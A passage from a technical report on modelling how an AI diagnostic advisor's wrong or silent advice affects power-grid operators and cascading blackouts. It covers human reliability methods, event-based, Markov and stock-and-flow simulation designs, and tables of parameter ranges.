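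A separate account of each kind of advisor failure would give each its own error rate and follow rate. Suppose the advisor gives a wrong diagnosis in 3% of events and stays silent in another 2%. Operators follow 40% of the wrong diagnoses, and 80% take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. If operators who aren't misled fail 20% of the time, as they would unaided, wrong diagnoses lead to about 16 failures per 1,000 events and silence leads to about 17. A single combined error rate would hide the fact that silence leads to slightly more failures despite being rarer.

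### What expert judgement can supply

None of the values above comes from measuring how often control-room operators follow an AI advisor's wrong advice. The NRC supports IDHEAS-ECA with simulator records, operating experience, published experiments and expert judgement, so its general factors have more evidence behind them than SPAR-H's. But the dependency guidance has no impact value for wrong advice from software. An analyst who needs one must borrow a value meant for something else or ask experts to estimate one.

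Experts can supply the structure of the model because they know which meters the advisor and operators share, which faults look alike, how long a second diagnosis takes and whether control rooms normally phone each other. They can also set bounds, which are enough for some decisions. In the SPAR-H example with an advisor that is wrong in 5% of events, a single control room fails in 2% of events if operators never follow wrong advice and in 6% if they always do. Both rates are far below the 20% without an advisor.

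Bounds don't settle whether an advisor shared by three control rooms makes joint failure more or less common. All three rooms fail together in 0.04% of events if operators never follow wrong advice and in 5% if they always do, compared with 0.8% for unaided rooms that fail independently. The advisor makes joint failure more common once operators follow wrong advice more than about 43% of the time. THERP offers no level of dependence between 14% and 50%, so two experts who agree about everything that happens in the control room could still reach opposite conclusions about whether the advisor helps. An expert who called the dependence between advisor and operator moderate would predict joint failure in 0.16% of events, while one who called it high would predict 1.1%.

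A fairly small exercise could settle that disagreement. If 20 operators each received one convincing wrong diagnosis in a training simulator, about three would follow it if the true rate were 14%, and ten if it were 50%. But if the true rate were close to 43%, measuring it to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 operators, more than many companies employ in their control rooms. Companies would have to pool their results or collect them over years of routine training. Bye raises what he calls a wild idea, that an AI could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. Doing this in a training simulator would also measure the follow rate, and the Berlin results suggest the practice might lower that rate.

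## Cascade simulations with operator error, and how to add an advisor

A cascade simulation can calculate how an operator's error affects the grid, including whether it leads to further errors. A few research groups have simulated operators who make mistakes, and a modeller can add an advisor to their models.

### An operator who can overlook an overload

Anghel and colleagues simulate a transmission grid as a list of timed events, such as random line failures and repairs. When a line becomes overloaded, the operator disconnects it with probability p₁, leaves it to overheat with probability p₂, or redispatches generators and cuts some customers' supply with probability p₃, where p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1. Leaving the line to overheat represents cases where the state estimator fails or the operator misjudges the situation.

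The test grid has 100 nodes, 133 lines and 24 generators, and supplies about 2,000 megawatts to local customers. In one example, four high-voltage lines fail at once and overload four others by 8% to 20%. If the operator does nothing, two of the overloaded lines trip after 3.6 hours, more lines trip over the next 40 minutes, and customers lose 974 megawatts. If the operator cuts supply immediately, the loss is 108 megawatts, or 73 if the operator also adjusts the generators.

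The operator has 3.6 hours here, so an advisor that saved ten minutes would make no difference. But if an advisor convinced the operator that the overload readings were false, customers could lose 900 megawatts of power.

Anghel and colleagues did not measure the average cost of such mistakes. In their longer runs, they set p₃ to 1, so the operator always redispatched, and varied how far lines could exceed their ratings before the operator acted. Acting exactly at the rating cost the least, by a factor of at least five. They also did not fit their failure and repair rates to utility records.

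### Errors that become more likely as the cascade grows

*Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids During Cascading Failures* (Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) links the operator's error probability to the size of the cascade. Its model is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. The state consists of the number of failed lines, one of four levels of pressure on the operators, and whether the cascade has stopped. At each step, either the cascade stops or one more line fails.

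Power-flow simulations with a perfect operator supply the chance of stopping. The model then multiplies this chance by

$$g = 1 - b \cdot \text{HEP}$$

where HEP is the human error probability from SPAR-H and b is a weight for how much an error matters at that stage. Wang and colleagues developed the model with the help of historical blackouts and interviews with operators, but chose the weights by judgement. The table shows the levels for their test grid, which has 118 nodes and 186 lines. The last two columns follow from their multipliers for time and stress and SPAR-H's base rate for a diagnosis.

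| Failed lines | Or largest failed line | Time × stress | Weight b | HEP | Factor g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Up to 80 MW | 0.1 × 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 6 to 10 | 80 to 500 MW | 1 × 2 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 11 to 50 | 500 MW or more | 10 × 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| More than 50 | – | Too little time | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Operators barely affect the outcome in the last row, because a large blackout has already happened.

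When demand was 75% of generating capacity, the probability of a blackout fell exponentially with its size if the operator was perfect, but human error gave it a *power-law tail*. The probability then fell much more slowly, so very large blackouts remained a real possibility. When demand was 90% of capacity, the tail appeared even with a perfect operator. On a grid with less sensitive relays and almost no limits on cutting customers' supply, it did not appear at any loading tested, even with human error. An advisor's effect may therefore depend on how stressed the grid is, so a modeller should test several loadings.

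The published formulas also show that the result is sensitive to the error rate. With a perfect operator, 75% loading and the example's other settings, the cascade has about a 6% chance of stopping after each failure once nine lines are out. A cascade that has reached 11 lines then has an 8% chance of going beyond 50. With the HEP of 0.5 from the table, that chance is 55%. If the analyst used SPAR-H's base rate for an action, which is ten times lower, it would be 10%.

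An advisor that gave operators nominal instead of minimal time would also cut the HEP tenfold and the chance to 10%. This is another form of the delay-only model.

Wrong advice is harder to include. In the first row of the table, b is 10, so any HEP above 0.1 makes the chance of stopping negative. Operators who follow wrong advice 40% of the time have an HEP far above that limit. A modeller could avoid this by averaging over right and wrong advice, but the average would hide the events in which the advisor misleads everyone. The model also treats all operators as one, so it cannot represent several control rooms without further changes.

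*Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids* (2019 conference paper) uses a related model in which the error probability also depends on operators' training and experience.

### Failed diagnosis and failed action

Giving operators a low chance of stopping the cascade does not show how they can also make it worse. *Modeling manual corrective actions in probabilistic risk assessment of cascading outages* (Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux, 2024) combines human reliability analysis, which supplies the probability that a manual correction fails, with *optimal power flow*, which finds the best adjustment of generators and demand within the grid's limits. The combined method is called HRA-OPF. The paper compares the risk of lost supply with no manual corrections, perfect ones and imperfect ones on two standard test grids, the New England Test System and the Reliability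 Test System.

In a second paper, Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) distinguish failures of diagnosis from failures of action and allow for a wider range of consequences. They apply this version to the New England grid and vary several assumptions, including the base probability of operator failure.

This distinction is useful for modelling an advisor, because one that only diagnoses changes only the first kind of failure, while one that also prepares the orders changes both. The distinction also separates an operator who does nothing from one who carries out the wrong correction without error.

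None of these models includes an AI advisor, and no published infrastructure simulation appears to include one that can mislead its operators. The closest is the failed state estimator in the model by Anghel and colleagues. Their model decides at random, separately for each overload, whether the estimator has failed, whereas the real tools in 2003 stayed out of service for much of the afternoon. *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* (2016) varies only the operator's average response time and leaves the quality of decisions to later work.

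### Adding the advisor, event by event

A modeller could add an advisor to a grid simulation with the following steps, which start after a fault overloads a line and the simulation has calculated the time window.

1. Draw whether the telemetry is sound. Control rooms that read the same meter share the result.
2. Draw whether the advisor is right, wrong or silent, with a higher chance of error if the telemetry is faulty. Make one draw per advisor and give the result to every room that uses it. If the advice is wrong, also draw which wrong cause it names.
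3. For each operator, draw whether they check the advice, with a lower probability when little time is left. If they check wrong advice, draw whether they recognise the error.
4. Draw the diagnosis time from a distribution that depends on the results so far.
5. Calculate the correction for the fault that the operator believes in, and apply it to the real state of the simulated grid.
6. Once the equipment has had time to respond, compare the flows with what the operator expected. If they differ and the operator notices, start a second diagnosis with its own delay.
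7. If the window closes first, trip the line, recalculate the flows and return to the first step for any new overloads.

Step 3 splits the follow rate in two. If operators check with probability c and a check exposes the error with probability s, the follow rate is

$$f = 1 - cs$$

The Berlin experiments give rough values for c and s. Assuming that everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, c was 83% and s was 69% in the first experiment, and they were 93% and 94% in the second. Keeping c and s separate is important because time pressure may stop operators from checking, while a faulty meter may make their checks useless.

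Step 4 can follow the diffusion model, in which operators take the same time to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, and longer to reject it. Checking the advice also adds time. If the advisor is silent and no other alarm sounds, operators may not start the diagnosis at all.

Step 5 departs most from existing practice. To model a misled operator, the modeller can take the optimisation that Schläpfer and colleagues use and run it on a copy of the grid that contains the wrong fault, instead of on the true state. The power flows then determine whether following wrong advice leads to failure, whereas in the event tree it always did. Some wrong corrections will relieve the line by luck, and others will overload neighbouring lines.

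The modeller must also decide how long an advisor's error lasts. After another line trips, the advisor may detect the fault or repeat its mistake, particularly if a broken data connection caused it. A simple rule is to keep the previous error with some probability and otherwise draw again.

Operators can use an advisor only while the cascade is slow. *Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade* (Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau, 2014) separates an initial phase, in which lines heat up gradually, from the fast cascade that may follow. Once the fast phase begins, the simulation should skip the operator and let only automatic protection act on the grid.

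### As agent rules

In an agent-based simulation, each data source, advisor and control room can be a separate object. A data source is either sound or faulty. An advisor reads one or more data sources and stores its current diagnosis. A control room stores what its operators believe the cause is, how much they rely on the advisor, their unaided skill, and whether they are diagnosing, acting or waiting for a response.

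The control room needs only a few rules:

- When advice arrives, decide whether to check it and schedule the end of the diagnosis.
- When the diagnosis ends, order the correction for the believed cause.
- When the equipment should have responded, compare the expected and measured flows.
- If they do not match, discard the believed cause and start again with the time that remains.
- If another room phones with a different diagnosis, check the advice again.

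To give three rooms a shared advisor, the modeller connects them to one advisor object. Giving each room its own copy, with separate random draws, makes the errors independent. The rule for phone calls needs no further changes, because rooms that share a wrong diagnosis will have nothing to disagree about.

The event list of Anghel and colleagues is a convenient starting point because it already discards a pending overheating failure when an earlier event changes the flows. A modeller could add events for the end of a diagnosis and the response to a correction, and cancel them in the same way when a new failure makes them obsolete. This also keeps the operator model simple enough to simulate many times. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling of Electric Grids Operators* recommends methods that scale to large grids for the same reason.

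### As stocks and flows

A system dynamics model can divide the unresolved overloads into three stocks. U contains those in a first diagnosis, W those with a wrong correction in place, and V those in a second diagnosis:

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \lambda - \frac{U}{\tau_1} - \frac{U}{T}$$

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{qU}{\tau_1} - \frac{W}{\tau_r} - \frac{W}{T}$$

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{W}{\tau_r} - \frac{V}{\tau_2} - \frac{V}{T}$$

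New overloads arrive at rate λ, and a line trips after an average time T if nobody relieves it. The first response takes τ₁ on average, noticing that a correction has failed takes τᵣ, and the second response takes τ₂. A share q of first diagnoses is wrong. In the long run, the share of overloads that end in a trip is

$$p = 1 - \frac{T}{T+\tau_1}\left[1-q+q\,\frac{T}{T+\tau_r}\,\frac{T}{T+\tau_2}\right]$$

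Suppose T is 20 minutes, τ₁ is 10 minutes, τᵣ is 7 minutes and τ₂ is 16 minutes. With right advice, q is zero and 33% of overloads end in a trip. With wrong advice and a follow rate of 40%, 49% end in a trip. If the advisor is wrong in 5% of events, the average trip rate is 34%.

It is tempting to enter the average share of wrong diagnoses, 2%, as a constant. This also gives 34%, but it spreads the advisor's errors evenly over all events. The difference appears once tripped lines overload others. If each trip causes 1.8 new overloads on average, one initial overload leads to a total of

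$$N = \frac{1}{1-1.8\,p}$$

overloads, including the first. With the constant q, the total is always 2.6. With an advisor that is either right or wrong for a whole event, it is 2.5 in 95% of events and 8.5 in the other 5%, with an average of 2.8. The average has barely changed, but one event in 20 is more than three times as large as the others.

A stock-and-flow model should therefore draw the advisor's correctness at the start of each run, set q accordingly, and be run many times. If there are several control rooms, each needs its own set of stocks, but rooms that share an advisor should share one draw. These equations also give the delays and time windows exponential distributions, so an agent-based model is better where the exact length of the window matters.

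### Reliance and skill over the years

A cascade lasts hours, but operators' skill and their reliance on the advisor change over months or years. The modeller can first simulate years of routine faults, then start each cascade with the skill and reliance that operators have reached.

Let R be the operator's reliance on the advisor, from zero to one. Each correct piece of advice closes a share α of the gap between R and one. Each error the operator discovers reduces R to a fraction of its previous value. If the roughly 20 correct diagnoses that restored trust in Berlin closed 90% of the gap, α is about 11%.

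The effect of a discovered error should fade more slowly for checking than for R, as it did in Berlin. The modeller should also include runs in which only discovered errors change how often operators check, because correct advice alone did not measurably raise the follow rate in Berlin.

Skill K can fade with disuse and recover with practice:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = hn(1-K) - \frac{K}{\tau_K}$$

In this equation, n is the number of unaided diagnoses per year, h is how much skill each one restores, and τ_K is the time constant of skill fading. Suppose h is 0.2 and τ_K is two years. An operator who diagnoses 50 faults a year unaided settles at a skill of 0.95. If the advisor reduces the number to five, skill falls to 0.67, and adding 12 simulator exercises a year raises it to 0.87. The simulation can divide the normal unaided diagnosis time by K, so that lost skill slows diagnosis when operators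 reject the advice or the advisor stops working.

These numbers are invented, and the laboratory evidence for skill loss is weak. A company can still include skill loss in the simulation to test whether it would change the company's decision.

### A test in three runs

Three versions of the simulation can show how much a delay-only model leaves out and why.

| Run | Advice | Draws for different rooms |
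|---|---|---|
| Delay-only | Shortens the delay and is never wrong | Separate delays |
| Independent errors | Can be wrong, as can operators | Separate |
| Correlated errors | Same error rates | Shared wherever rooms share an advisor or a meter |

All three runs should use the same initial faults, demand and weather, so that differences between their results are not due to chance variation in these inputs. Comparing the delay-only run with the independent-error run shows the effect of mistakes in individual rooms. Comparing independent with correlated errors shows the effect of several rooms failing at once, provided each room has the same probability of failure in both runs.

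To keep that probability equal, the run with independent errors should remove only the links between rooms. It has to preserve the link between advisor and operator within each room, since a faulty meter may mislead both. The modeller can then check on a single, isolated event that each room fails equally often in both runs.

Once the cascade is under way, the error rates may differ, because simultaneous failures cause more overloads and leave less time to deal with the next ones. The modeller should not adjust them to remove the difference, which is part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

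The results should include the mean loss and how often losses exceed several thresholds, because when rooms share an advisor's errors, three rooms fail together more often even though the average number of failing rooms stays the same. Operators may also matter more in large events than in small ones. On a model of the Swiss grid, Schläpfer and colleagues found that an operator who acted after 15 minutes prevented a high fraction of blackouts above 200 megawatts. They suggest that large blackouts more often develop through a sequence of failures, which gives the operator more chance to intervene.

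To estimate a small probability P with a standard error of 10% of P, a modeller needs about 100/P runs. All three rooms failed in 1.57% of events with a shared advisor and 0.017% with independent errors, so estimating these rates takes roughly 6,300 and 590,000 runs respectively. A modeller can use fewer runs by simulating right and wrong advice separately and weighting the results by how often each occurs. When the advice is wrong, all three rooms fail in 31% of events, so about 220 runs are enough for that case.

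If the three versions give similar results at every loading and threshold that matters, the simpler model is good enough for that grid. A company deciding whether to buy the advisor also needs a run without it, in which operators can still make mistakes, including shared ones.

### When a shorter delay is enough

A delay-only model is adequate when operators can reverse their actions, see the results quickly and work in a single control room, and when the advisor's errors are rare or easy to recognise. A pumping station might meet these conditions if operators can switch a pump back on within a minute and the tank takes hours to empty. A wrong diagnosis would then slow them down a little, and the modeller could include that time in the delay.

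These conditions can partly replace one another. Suppose operators with correct advice still miss the window in 2.2% of events, as in the event tree, and the modeller accepts an error of a tenth of that, or 0.22 percentage points. If operators follow 40% of wrong advice and never recover, the advisor can be wrong in at most 0.55% of events. If they recover from nine in ten of these mistakes, the limit rises to 5.5%.

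Redispatch on a power grid is reversible in principle, but it uses up part of the time window, so reversibility alone does not justify a delay-only model. A long window is also insufficient if nothing reveals the mistake, as in Ohio in 2003. Modelling a single control room this way also requires operators who seldom misdiagnose faults unaided, because the model omits the benefit of an advisor preventing such errors.

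Karangelos and Wehenkel's method assesses whether the possible failure of corrective control is a noteworthy or a negligible risk. They tested it on one area of the Reliability Test System. The method can be used to screen for cases where the grid can tolerate failed corrections, and where the quality of the advice therefore matters little. With several control rooms, the screening would also have to include corrections that fail together, since a grid may survive any one failure but not all of them at once.

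### Values and ranges

No good measurements exist for the values marked "assumption" in the table, so they are only starting points. The ranges are also judgements, chosen to be wider than the available data.

| Parameter | Best source | Starting value | Range to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | Line ratings, or the heating formula of Anghel and colleagues | 20 minutes | 10 minutes to 4 hours |
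| Median unaided diagnosis time | Simulator times reported by Massaiu | 12 minutes | 6 to 20 minutes |
| Spread of diagnosis times, σ | Assumption | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Diagnosis time saved by right advice | Hsieh and colleagues | 25% | 0 to 50% |
| Unaided misdiagnosis | SPAR-H, with the multipliers used by Wang and colleagues | 10% | 1% to 50%, rising during a cascade |
| Error in carrying out an action | SPAR-H | 0.1% | 0.01% to 5% |
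| Faulty telemetry | Assumption | 1% | 0.1% to 5% |
| Advisor wrong, telemetry sound | Assumption, until a replay of past faults | 5% | 0.5% to 20% |
| Advisor wrong, telemetry faulty | Assumption | 60% | 30% to 100% |
| Advisor's error persists after another line trips | Assumption | 80% | 0 to 100% |
| Correlation between different advisors' errors | *The ORCA Benchmark* | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Operator checks the advice | Manzey and colleagues | 85% | 50% to 95% |
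| Reduction in checking when time is short | Assumption | Half | None to complete |
| Check exposes wrong advice | Manzey and colleagues | 70% | 40% to 95%, near zero with a faulty meter |
| Operator takes silence to mean no fault | Bahner and colleagues | 80% at first, 20% after a known miss | 20% to 95% |
| Second diagnosis and correction | Assumption | 16 minutes | 8 to 30 minutes |
| Correct diagnoses needed to restore reliance | Assumption, guided by Berlin trust ratings | 20 | 5 to 200 |
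| Time constant of skill fading | Assumption | 2 years | 6 months to no fading |

Varying one parameter at a time could miss the worst combinations, because the effects of several parameters multiply. For example, a high advisor error rate and poor checking by operators each do limited harm without the other. The modeller should therefore draw whole sets of values from these ranges and run all three versions with each set. If the case for the advisor holds for some sets and fails for others, comparing those sets will show which parameter the company most needs to measure.
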